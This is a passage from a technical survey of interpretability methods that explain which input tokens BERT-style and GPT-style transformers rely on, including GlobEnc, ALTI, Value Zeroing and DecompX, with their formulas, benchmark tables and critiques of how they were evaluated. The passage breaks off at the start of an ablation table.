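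In the first layer, all three scores correlate negatively with saliency, between −0.47 and −0.50, but in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the first layer's attention weights agreed fairly well with the gradients.

With rollout, the correlation levels off after a few layers. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that BERT has identified the decisive tokens by then and that the last layers only adjust their order, though the predicted class may still change. Rollout itself probably contributes to the flat curve, because each token keeps most of its vector in every layer, so multiplying in another layer changes the CLS row only slightly.

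A similar doubt applies to their observation that other tokens' rows in the last layer also concentrate on the words that express sentiment. BERT may well spread this information to every position during fine-tuning, but repeated multiplication also tends to make rows more alike, as Biccari and colleagues showed for ordinary rollout.

### Hidden Token Attribution

Saliency compares the input with the final prediction, so it cannot check the scores inside a layer. For this purpose, Modarressi and colleagues adapted Hidden Token Attribution (HTA), a method by Brunner and colleagues that uses the gradient of one internal vector with respect to another. They multiplied the gradient by the input vector, as in gradient-times-input saliency:

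$$c_{i\leftarrow j}=\left\|\frac{\partial\tilde x_i}{\partial x_j}\odot x_j\right\|_F$$

In BERT-base, the derivative is a 768 by 768 matrix, and the subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gradient passes through the entire layer, so it includes the feed-forward network and the change in the attention weights when $x_j$ changes, both of which GlobEnc leaves out.

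The results for individual layers agree with the ablation. Scores that included only the first normalization correlated considerably less with HTA than scores with neither normalization or with both. So including only the first normalization makes the scores worse even before rollout multiplies the layers. However, HTA measures influence on the layer's final output, so this test disadvantages scores taken from the middle of the layer.

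HTA is too slow for routine use. In BERT-base, a text of 20 tokens has 184,320 output numbers across the 12 layers, and standard software calculates the gradient of each one in a separate backward pass. On one consumer graphics card, HTA took about two hours for 256 SST-2 sentences, while computing all eight kinds of layer score for the same sentences took 5 seconds.

### BERT-large and ELECTRA

Modarressi and colleagues repeated the ablation on BERT-large and on ELECTRA-base, a model of the same general design that learns to detect replaced words instead of filling in hidden ones. Each cell gives the rank correlations for SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, in that order:

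| Layer score | BERT-large | ELECTRA-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.38 / −0.61 / −0.41 | −0.37 / −0.31 / 0.02 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.44 / 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.12 / 0.21 |
| With real residual | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.44 |
| With first normalization | −0.07 / −0.35 / 0.06 | −0.24 / −0.16 / −0.07 |
| With both normalizations | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.68 / 0.47 |

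In BERT-large and ELECTRA, the order of the methods is mostly the same as in BERT-base, and the collapse with the first normalization occurs in both. The two normalizations together matter more than in BERT-base, with gains of up to 0.11 in BERT-large and 0.14 in ELECTRA. GlobEnc agrees less well with saliency in ELECTRA than in either BERT model, especially on HateXplain.

### What agreement with saliency can establish

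These experiments show that GlobEnc approximates a gradient method, which is weaker than showing that it is faithful. Saliency is an approximation, and HTA is another gradient measure, so the two checks could share the same errors. Masking tests, which later researchers applied to GlobEnc, test faithfulness more directly.

The comparison has other limits. Modarressi and colleagues calculated saliency for the correct class, so when the model was wrong, saliency explained the score of a class it had not chosen. GlobEnc scores contributions to the CLS vector without reference to any class. On MNLI, which has three classes, saliency gives separate scores for each class, but GlobEnc gives only one explanation for all three. It therefore cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

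Saliency and GlobEnc might also agree partly because both favor rare words or words with long input vectors, regardless of their role in the decision. Saliency multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector, and GlobEnc's scores depend on the lengths of vectors computed from that input. Ranking tokens by frequency or by input vector length would show how much agreement such a simple rule can achieve, but none of the eight methods in the ablation does this.

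Saliency takes one forward and one backward pass, so it could be computed directly if agreement with it were the only goal. GlobEnc has the practical advantage of also scoring how much every input token contributed to every other token at every layer. HTA can provide these scores too, but it took roughly 1,400 times as much computation in this experiment.

### Choosing words for other models

A more recent application uses GlobEnc to shorten prompts. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, scored the tokens of a prompt with a BERT-sized model, kept the highest-ranked ones in their original order, and gave the shortened text to a much larger language model. To check whether the ranking mattered, they also kept random tokens and the lowest-ranked ones. With half of the tokens, the share of correct answers was:

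| Tokens kept | Sentiment (o3-mini) | Common-sense questions (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | Mathematics (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.961 |
| Top half by GlobEnc | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.332 |
| Random half | 0.886 | 0.713 | 0.058 |
| Bottom half by GlobEnc | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.014 |

GlobEnc's ranking clearly helps identify which words can be deleted from a text. But on sentiment, deleting words at random lowers the score by only 7 points, so keeping the top-ranked half of the words can improve little on it. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have seen the test questions in training, but note that ordinary robustness to missing words could also explain the result.

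They also derive a limit on the harm from deleting a set $D$ of $q$ tokens, where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$:

$$\text{harm}(D)\;\le\;C\sum_{i\in D}s_i+\frac{\delta}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

The first term is smallest when the lowest-ranked tokens are deleted. The second accounts for pairs of tokens that do more damage when deleted together than the sum of their separate effects, with an excess of at most $\delta$ per pair. This second term grows roughly with the square of the number of deleted tokens, which fits the steep fall in mathematics, where a solution may need every number and condition.

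The limit assumes that deleting token $i$ alone does at most $C s_i$ harm. Raiyan and colleagues treat this as the kind of faithfulness that GlobEnc should provide, but they acknowledge that they did not test it or estimate $C$. If all the scores are positive, a large enough $C$ satisfies the assumption for any ranking, even a random one, so the formula is informative only if $C$ is small. The scores also come from one model and the harm occurs in another, so the experiment tests whether GlobEnc finds words that are generally important for a task. It provides little evidence about whether GlobEnc correctly explains the model that produced the scores. Raiyan and colleagues warn that the method may delete a negation or a numerical limit, and advise against using it where a correct answer depends on every constraint in the prompt.

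## Measuring change instead of length: ALTI and Value Zeroing

A long vector can have little effect on the output, because other tokens' vectors may cancel it or much of its length may come from a single outlying dimension. ALTI (2022) therefore scores a token by how close its vector is to the layer's output, and Value Zeroing (2023) removes what the token passes on through attention and measures how much the output changes. Both methods use rollout to combine the scores across layers.

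### ALTI: closeness to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, short for "Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions". It starts from Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition up to the first normalization, in which token $j$ contributes the vector $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}$ to token $i$'s new vector $\tilde z_i$. ALTI measures the L1 distance between the two, which is the sum of the absolute differences in all dimensions. It subtracts this distance from the L1 length of the output, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total so that each row sums to 1:

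$$d_{ij}=\|\tilde z_i-\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}\|_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\;\|\tilde z_i\|_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\;\|\tilde z_i\|_1-d_{ik})}$$

A token gets a positive score only if its vector is closer to the output than a vector of zeros would be.

In the three-token example with the residual connection, and leaving out normalization, the output for token C is (1.4, 2.3, −3.7), with an L1 length of 7.4:

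| Token | Vector | Distance to output | 7.4 minus distance | ALTI score | Share of ordinary (L2) lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 7.8 | −0.4 | 0% | 5% |
| B | (0.6, 0, −0.6) | 6.2 | 1.2 | 15% | 16% |
| C | (1, 2.3, −3.3) | 0.8 | 6.6 | 85% | 79% |

The subtraction works like a signed length. A component adds its size if it has the same sign as the output's component and is no larger, and subtracts its size if it has the opposite sign. No component in the example is too large, so the three differences add up to exactly 7.4. Replacing A's −0.4 with zero discards the sign, so A scores the same as a token that supplied nothing. This is one form of the criticism in *Contribution Weights* that distances cannot distinguish support from opposition.

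### Why lengths can mislead

Ferrando and colleagues' main argument concerns anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two random token vectors is often close to 1, the value for identical directions. On 500 film review sentences, they found that the vectors that tokens contribute to the attention block's output are much less alike, and in the first layers point in almost random directions. A longer contribution would always add more to the output if all contributions pointed the same way, but when directions vary, two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the sum.

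Their second argument is that outlying dimensions dominate the ordinary L2 length, because it squares each component. In the earlier example, where one of 768 equal components grows by a factor of 20, that component accounts for 34 percent of the squared L2 length but only 2.5 percent of the L1 length.

An ablation separates the two changes. Ferrando and colleagues applied rollout to the lengths of the contributed vectors, to ALTI with L2 distances, and to ALTI with L1 distances. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over four datasets:

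| Layer score | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| L2 distance | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.276 |
| L1 distance (ALTI) | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.314 |

Replacing lengths with distances accounts for most of the improvement, and for nearly all of it in BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that L1 helps BERT less because BERT's vectors are less anisotropic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to lengths, because it measures them just after the first normalization, where they were least reliable in the GlobEnc experiments. But GlobEnc, which also includes the second normalization, averages only about 0.19 on BERT in the same tests. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference. Since L2 distances also work well after the first normalization, outlying dimensions alone probably don't explain why lengths fail there.

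### Masking tests of ALTI

The four datasets were SST-2, IMDB, restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and a subject-verb agreement task. In the last of these, the model sees a sentence such as "At least four players from the 1983 draft now ... as coaches" and must decide whether the hidden verb is singular or plural. The explanation is then the mask token's row of the rollout matrix instead of the CLS row. Among the comparison methods was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 100 steps between an uninformative input (here a row of mask tokens) and the real one. Each cell gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency (lower is better) for BERT:

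| Dataset | Rollout | GlobEnc | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.255 / 0.022 |
| IMDB | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.308 / 0.031 |
| Agreement | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.279 / 0.149 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

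ALTI also came first with RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On average it improved on integrated gradients by 58 percent in comprehensiveness and 38 percent in sufficiency. Its only tie was with another version of integrated gradients, on sufficiency for Yelp. (The paper's ablation gives BERT a comprehensiveness of 0.221 on Yelp instead of 0.255, which is still well ahead of the other methods.)

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, who also developed GlobEnc, partly confirmed the result in *DecompX* (2023). They replaced the tokens each method ranked highest with mask tokens, and BERT's confidence fell more with ALTI's rankings than with GlobEnc's on all four datasets. However, integrated gradients did better than ALTI on MNLI, with an average drop of 0.579 against 0.515, and on QNLI, with 0.381 against 0.355. Both tasks require the model to relate two texts, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had tested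 only single texts.

Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether ALTI gives similar explanations for similar models. They fine-tuned ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared the explanations for every pair of copies. ALTI's rankings, and its choice of the top quarter of tokens, agreed more closely across copies than those of the gradient methods. This is desirable if the copies work alike, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always picked the rarest words would agree perfectly across all ten copies.

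ALTI ignores the feed-forward network and, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier, so like GlobEnc it gives the same explanation for every class.

### Value Zeroing: removing a token from the mix

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, objected that the earlier methods leave out the feed-forward network, which contains most of a layer's parameters. Their method, Value Zeroing, includes it by running the layer again:

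1. Compute the layer normally and keep its attention weights and the output $\tilde x_i$ for every token $i$.
2. Set token $j$'s value vector to zero in all heads. Leave the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.
3. Compute the rest of the layer, including both residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward network. Call the new outputs $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Score token $j$ by the cosine distance between the two outputs:

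$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big)$$

The procedure repeats these steps for every token and every layer, always starting from the layer's original input. Mohebbi and colleagues keep the token's vector because deleting it would also change the token's query and key, and so the attention weights. The score would then reflect both the loss of the token's information and a change in where other tokens attend.

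The method needs no gradients, but it must recompute each layer once per token, so explaining a 100-token text takes roughly as much computation as 100 extra runs of the model. That is far more than GlobEnc's single run but far less than Hidden Token Attribution needs.

Cosine distance ignores changes that affect only a vector's length. This matters little in BERT, where the final normalization largely fixes the length. Mohebbi and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance, and found the same pattern.

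Unlike the decomposition methods, Value Zeroing lets the standard deviations in the normalizations change when it removes a token's contribution. It also handles the feed-forward network without approximation. The score is therefore based on what the layer would have computed without that contribution if the attention weights had stayed the same.

### Two different questions about the residual

Value Zeroing and ALTI can give almost opposite results because they treat the residual connection differently. In the three-token example, removing B's value vector changes C's output from (1.4, 2.3, −3.7) to (0.8, 2.3, −3.1), a cosine distance of 0.0088. Removing A's or C's value vector instead gives a distance of about 0.0007. Still ignoring normalization and the feed-forward network, Value Zeroing's scores, scaled to sum to 100 percent, are 6.4 percent for A, 86.5 percent for B and 7.1 percent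 for C, whereas ALTI gave C 85 percent.

The difference arises because Value Zeroing removes only what C passes to itself through attention, (0, 0.3, −0.3), and leaves C's old vector in the residual connection. ALTI counts both, so it measures where the new vector as a whole comes from, while Value Zeroing measures which token's value vector matters most within attention.

Mohebbi and colleagues defend leaving the residual alone. They object that the residual dominates the context-mixing ratio, which suggested that BERT mixes little. The residual carries a vector that already mixes many words, so keeping it does not mean keeping only the original word. This is a fair point about interpretation, but it does not make the ratio wrong as a description of one layer. Leaving the residual alone also creates a problem for rollout, which needs the share of each old vector that survives in order to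 follow information through several layers. Value Zeroing's scores don't include that share, so anyone using rollout has to assume a value or leave it out.

### Tests on grammatical agreement

To test the method, Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences in which a single cue word determines the correct form of another word. In "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", the plural noun "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". They took 4,276 such sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts, and hid the word whose form depends on the cue. They used half of the sentences for fine-tuning and half for testing. BERT chose the right form in 96 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 99 percent after, so it must have used the cue in some way.

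They first measured how much of the mask token's row each method assigned to the cue word. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing scores did throughout the layers, including in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Value-weighted attention did much better than raw attention, but adding the residual and the first normalization made the cue seem unimportant again. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly without rollout.

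Part of this result follows from the measure. Since the mask token keeps most of its old vector in BERT's middle and late layers, a score that includes the residual can give the cue only a small share, even if it ranks the cue above every other word. Mohebbi and colleagues also used average precision, which depends only on the ranking, but the mask token can still rank first, and then the average precision for a single cue token is at most 0.5 instead of 1. So the test shows convincingly that Value Zeroing finds the cue, but not that the scores with the residual misdescribe the layer.

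The next test asked whether layers that appear to draw on the cue also contain the resulting information. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the mask token's vector whether the answer was singular or plural. They measured the probe's success by compression, which compares the cost of encoding $N$ labels from $K$ classes without any information to the cost of encoding them with the probe's help:

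$$\text{compression}=\frac{N\log_2K}{\text{description length with the probe}}$$

Random guessing gives a compression of 1. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing assigned more weight to the cue in the same two layers.

In a final test of the model as a whole, Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out one input token at a time and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct form. They compared these drops with each method's scores after rollout. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning. The probing comparison is between each layer's compression and the weight on the cue in that layer, so it uses GlobEnc and ALTI scores without rollout.

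| Score | Probing | Blanking out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| With real residual | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| With first normalization | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

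The probing correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Mohebbi and colleagues note that the probe's success increases steadily through the layers. Its rank correlation with any score therefore mostly measures whether that score also rises with depth. The correlation also covers only 12 layers, which makes the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 small. And because the residual preserves what earlier layers collected, a late layer can represent number well without taking anything new from the cue. The jumps at layers 4 and 9 are better evidence because they mark where new information appears.

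In the blanking test, Value Zeroing had the highest correlation of all methods, including the gradient ones, but it was still a modest 0.31. The methods differed, for example, on "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus" with "were" hidden. Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highly, while the gradient methods tended to favor "hat" and the attention-based scores concentrated on CLS.

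### The dispute over whole-model scores

Modarressi and colleagues, who developed DecompX, challenged this last test. They argue that rollout loses information, and that blanking out one token at a time is a naive standard for judging explanations because it undervalues words that can stand in for each other, like the adjectives in "The movie was great and amusing". Value Zeroing with rollout performed poorly when they applied it to RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI and masked the top-ranked tokens together.

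The second objection is weaker against the original experiment than against sentiment analysis, because Mohebbi and colleagues chose sentences with one decisive cue that no other word could replace. But that choice limits what the result can show, since most texts contain several words that support the same answer. Modarressi and colleagues concede that differences in setup may also explain the poor performance, as their models classified sentences while Mohebbi and colleagues' models filled in a missing word.

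Neither objection affects single-layer scores, which need no rollout. Value Zeroing measures an actual change in the layer's output, so a token with a high score did influence that output under the given attention weights. However, two tokens that supply opposite vectors can both receive high scores although their joint contribution is zero, because removing either one changes the output. Zero value vectors may also have been rare in training, so the feed-forward network could respond to them in unusual ways.

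### Speech recognition

The French speech study tests the layer scores in a different kind of model. Mohebbi and colleagues compared five models that transcribe speech. XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 have only an encoder, which converts the audio into vectors from which the model predicts the text. The three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper also have a decoder, which generates the transcript token by token while attending to both the audio vectors and the text so far.

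A spoken word covers many audio frames, about 19 on average in these recordings. The adapted method therefore sets the value vectors of all frames of the cue word to zero at once. It then averages the change over the set $\mathcal I$ of frames that belong to the ambiguous word:

$$S_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal I}\Big(1-\cos\big(\tilde x_n^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_n\big)\Big)$$

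In XLSR-53, the cue's contribution peaked at layers 10, 12 and 15, while an untrained copy of the model had low, uniform scores. A probe for singular and plural also improved sharply in the middle layers, especially at layer 10. Whisper medium's encoder, by contrast, used the cue little more than an untrained encoder did, except in a few layers near the top. Its decoder relied strongly on the cue, mainly through the word it had already written. Once "les" is in the transcript, the decoder can use it to identify "livres" as plural without needing the sound of "les".

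Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed this by changing the input. Silencing the cue in the audio greatly reduced the XLSR models' confidence in the correct spelling but hardly affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they replaced the written cue in its transcript with an unknown token. These results agree with the layer scores and do not depend on rollout. Redundancy is only a small problem here because each recording has one cue. Probing Whisper's decoder was less informative, since probes reached high accuracy even on the untrained version, probably by recognizing the word itself.

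Value Zeroing and value-weighted attention largely agreed in these models, though Value Zeroing indicated a stronger reliance on the cue in the decoder. Value-weighted attention, which takes less compute, would have led to the same conclusions. Including the feed-forward network mattered less here than using value vectors instead of raw attention.

### Text with several cues

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) later used Value Zeroing to compare BERT with GPT-2, a text generator. The test texts were Wikipedia biographies containing two to six cues, or words that could reveal the person's gender, with 287 texts for each number of cues. The models had to supply the last pronoun, and the analysis used only texts where they got it right. From the middle layers onwards, BERT drew mostly on the first cue, while GPT-2 drew on the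 later ones. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. BERT still favored the first cue when the researchers replaced the person's name with "he" or "she", so the effect was not specific to names.

To find out whether these cues affected the prediction and not only the internal vectors, Amirzadeh and colleagues used a variant called value patching. They ran the model on a second version of each text with all the gender cues reversed and saved the value vectors. They then processed the original text again with one token's value vector in one layer replaced by its counterpart from the reversed text. The score is the drop in the probability $p$ of the correct pronoun:

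$$\text{patching score}=p-p^{\neg j}$$

The results matched those from Value Zeroing, except that when a text had only two cues, the first influenced GPT-2 more than the second. These cues were the person's first and last names, and a last name usually doesn't indicate gender.

Patching avoids the unnatural vector of zeros and measures the effect on the answer directly. But it is not a fully independent check, because it also changes value vectors and keeps the original attention weights. The comparison covers only one small model of each type, so it cannot establish that encoders generally rely more on early cues and generators on late ones. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in training and in which words they can attend to, and GPT-2 chose the right pronoun in 78 percent of cases after fine-tuning, compared with 98 percent for BERT.

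### ALTI for the next word

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extended ALTI to text generators with a method called ALTI-Logit. It measures how much each input token raises or lowers the logit of a particular next word, which is the model's score for that word. The model computes this logit by multiplying the final vector at the last position by $U_w$, a learned vector for the word $w$. When normalization comes before each block, the final vector is a sum of what all the layers added, so the logit is also a sum.

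Let $a^{(\ell)}_j$ be the vector that position $j$ supplies to the last position through attention in layer $\ell$. Its direct effect on the logit is $a^{(\ell)}_jU_w$. By that layer, however, position $j$ already holds a mixture of input tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore divides the effect among them according to $R^{(\ell-1)}$, the ALTI rollout up to the layer below:

$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_j\big(a^{(\ell)}_j\,U_w\big)\,R^{(\ell-1)}_{js}$$

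Suppose two positions raise the logit of "time" by 10 and 4, and the input word "upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's. Then "upon" gets a score of 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Unlike ALTI's scores, these scores can be negative, and each set explains the logit of one specific output word. Subtracting the scores for "have" from those for "has", for instance, shows why the model predicted "has" rather than "have".

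Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on several sizes of GPT-2 and on OPT and BLOOM, using sentences where a grammatical rule or the context identifies the relevant earlier word. ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than gradient methods and methods that delete input tokens did. A simpler version that treated each position as if it still held only its original token did about equally well overall. Tracking the mixture of tokens at each position helped mainly when the relevant word was far from the prediction, as in sentences with a long phrase between subject and verb. Ferrando and colleagues also applied the method to translation models, where it produced word alignments similar to those people make.

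These tests score explanations by their agreement with grammar, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. ALTI-Logit also leaves a substantial part of the logit unexplained, because it does not divide the terms added by the feed-forward networks among the input tokens.

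## DecompX: carrying the decomposed vectors through to the predicted class

Unlike its predecessor GlobEnc, DecompX divides the output of every component, including the feed-forward networks, among the input tokens. Modarressi and colleagues dropped rollout and instead carried the decomposed vectors through every layer and then through the classifier. This gives each input token one score per class. The scores for a class sum to the model's score for it, and a negative score means that the token counted against the class. In masking tests on BERT, DecompX beat GlobEnc, ALTI and the gradient methods on all four datasets, and including the classifier improved the results most.

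### Vectors instead of scores

In every layer, DecompX writes the vector at position $i$ as a sum with one term for each input token $k$:

$$x_i^{(\ell)}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{(\ell)}$$

Before the first layer, each position contains only its own token, so $x_{i\leftarrow i}$ is the whole vector and all other terms are zero. Attention then mixes the terms using the same weights and matrices that it applies to complete vectors. Leaving biases aside for now,

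$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^h_{i,j}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_V^hW_O^h$$

Here $j$ is a position in the current layer and $k$ is a token of the original text. If a head gives "not" a weight of 0.6 at the position of "good", then "good" receives 0.6 times every term stored at "not", and each term stays linked to the input word it came from. The residual connections add terms that have the same $k$, and the normalizations work as in GlobEnc.

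Carrying the vectors forward avoids the loss of information in rollout. In the earlier example, token $k$'s vector (1, 1) was the sum of (1, 0) from token $j$ and (0, 1) from $k$ itself. DecompX keeps these two vectors separate, so if the next value matrix preserves only the second coordinate, $j$'s term becomes zero. Opposite vectors that arrive from the same token by different paths also cancel, because DecompX adds them before it computes any score.

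### One neuron, several answers

The feed-forward network contains the non-linear function $\phi$, which it applies to each of its 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, separately. DecompX replaces the curve of $\phi$ with a straight line through the origin and the point at which the neuron is operating. If $S$ is the neuron's total input and $a_k$ is the part that comes from token $k$, the token's share of the output is

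$$a_k\,\frac{\phi(S)}{S}$$

The parts add up to $S$, so the shares add up to $\phi(S)$, the neuron's exact output. Only the way DecompX divides this output among the tokens is approximate.

BERT's $\phi$ is GELU, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose token A supplies 3 to a neuron and token B supplies −2. The total input is 1 and the output is 0.84, so the line has a slope of 0.84. A therefore gets 2.52 and B gets −1.68.

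Other reasonable rules divide the same output differently. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, used the tangent to the curve instead of a line through the origin. A tangent usually misses the origin, and they put the difference into a separate term that belongs to no token. A third option is the Shapley value, the idea behind SHAP, which adds the tokens one at a time and averages each token's effect over all possible orders. The table compares the three rules for this neuron and for one where A supplies 2 and B supplies −3:

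| Rule | Inputs 3 and −2, output 0.84 | Inputs 2 and −3, output −0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (DecompX) | A 2.52, B −1.68 | A 0.32, B −0.48 |
| Tangent | A 3.25, B −2.17, no token −0.24 | A −0.17, B 0.25, no token −0.24 |
| Shapley value | A 1.94, B −1.10 | A 0.90, B −1.06 |

In the second case, the neuron would have produced 1.95 without B, so B has effectively switched it off. DecompX gives B a small score because the remaining output is small. The tangent reverses the signs because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −1. The Shapley value comes closest to B's full effect, but its score of −1.06 is only about half of the 2.11 by which B lowered the output.

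Modarressi and colleagues justify their rule for functions that pass through the origin and never decrease. They note that GELU does decrease for some negative inputs, but ignore this because its values there are small. They also considered giving each token its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely, but preferred a simple rule that preserves the total.

### How feed-forward networks change the mixing

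The other main treatment of the feed-forward network comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks. They divide each neuron's output using integrated gradients, with zero as the starting point, and contrast this with DecompX's "coarse linear approximation". Yet the two rules give the same shares. The neuron responds only to its total input, so the average gradient between zero and $S$ is the slope of the line through the origin:

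$$a_k\int_0^1\phi'(tS)\,dt=a_k\,\frac{\phi(S)}{S}$$

This gives DecompX's rule a better theoretical basis than DecompX itself does, but it also means integrated gradients understate suppression in the same way. The methods still differ in other ways, because Kobayashi and colleagues keep the biases in a separate term and analyse one layer at a time.

They also compared their rule with Shapley values on ten short sentences in BERT-tiny, and the two gave similar results for how much the network changes the mixing. The choice of rule may therefore matter less for a whole layer than for a single neuron, though the test was small. Larger tests are impractical because Shapley values took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token text, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

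Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much a feed-forward network strengthens or weakens what attention has brought in. They calculated each token's contribution to every other token before and after the network, then subtracted the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 1. This measure of change averaged 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT, and in the early layers of GPT-2.

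The networks tended to strengthen links within units of language. The pairs that gained most included pieces of the same word, names such as "Marshall Islands" and set phrases such as "rather than". In BERT's eleventh layer, most of the top pairs were repetitions of one word. Simple co-occurrence does not explain the pattern, because its correlation with the gains was only 0.06 to 0.14. In the example "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the network in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the mask token.

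The rest of the layer then undoes much of the change. In most layers, the vector that the second residual connection carries past the network is more than twice as long as the network's output. The next normalization shrinks the few dimensions in which that output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues excluded the 1 percent of dimensions with the smallest normalization weights (about eight of BERT's 768), the network's average effect on mixing fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost disappeared in GPT-2, at 0.02. This helps explain why GlobEnc could produce usable scores without including the network's output.

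### Biases and the sign of a score

Every linear step in BERT also adds a fixed bias vector, which comes from no token. Modarressi and colleagues share out each bias $b$ according to the size of its dot product with each token's term:

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|}{\sum_l|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow l}|}$$

Token $k$ then receives $\omega_k b$. The rule is meant to give more of the bias to tokens whose terms are long and aligned with it. Because the formula takes absolute values, a token whose term points directly against the bias also receives a share. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and accept that other rules are possible.

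Dividing the biases among the tokens makes the scores sum to the model's output, but it can also change the scores' signs. If a token has a score of −0.1 for a class and receives 0.3 from the biases, its score becomes 0.2 and it appears to support the class. Modarressi and colleagues argue that including the biases sets the correct zero point, and that without them the separator gets too much weight. But the zero point depends on the rule used to divide the biases, so the sign of a score close to zero means little.

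### The classification head

The classifier, or classification head, is the last step. In the usual BERT software it has an additional layer before the final matrix:

$$y=\tanh\left(\tilde x_{\mathrm{CLS}}W_{\mathrm{pool}}+b_{\mathrm{pool}}\right)W_{\mathrm{cls}}+b_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

The function tanh also passes through the origin, so DecompX can treat it like the neurons of the feed-forward network. The score $y_c$ for class $c$, before the softmax turns it into a probability, becomes

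$$y_c=\sum_{k}y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

BERT correctly labelled one MNLI example as entailment, meaning that the first sentence implies the second. GlobEnc and ALTI, whose scores don't depend on the class, gave weight to the words "or bolted" in this example. DecompX attributed little of the entailment score to these words and showed that they mattered for the contradiction label.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, tested whether such class-specific scores fall on the right words. They joined passages from different classes into one text and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell on the passage that belonged to it. Attention weights, which are the same for every class, scored 50 percent. DecompX scored higher, with 84 percent on news topics, 67 percent on hate speech and 63 percent on film reviews. Sampled Shapley values did better than DecompX on film reviews,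 at 71 percent.

The same approach works for other tasks with a different final layer. For example, a BERT model that answers questions marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage, and DecompX could explain each choice separately. Modarressi and colleagues describe this use but did not test it.

### Which part matters most

Modarressi and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the masking test on BERT-base. The table gives the average drop in the probability of the predicted class as they masked more and more of the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. The last two rows show GlobEnc with and without the feed-forward network.

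| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
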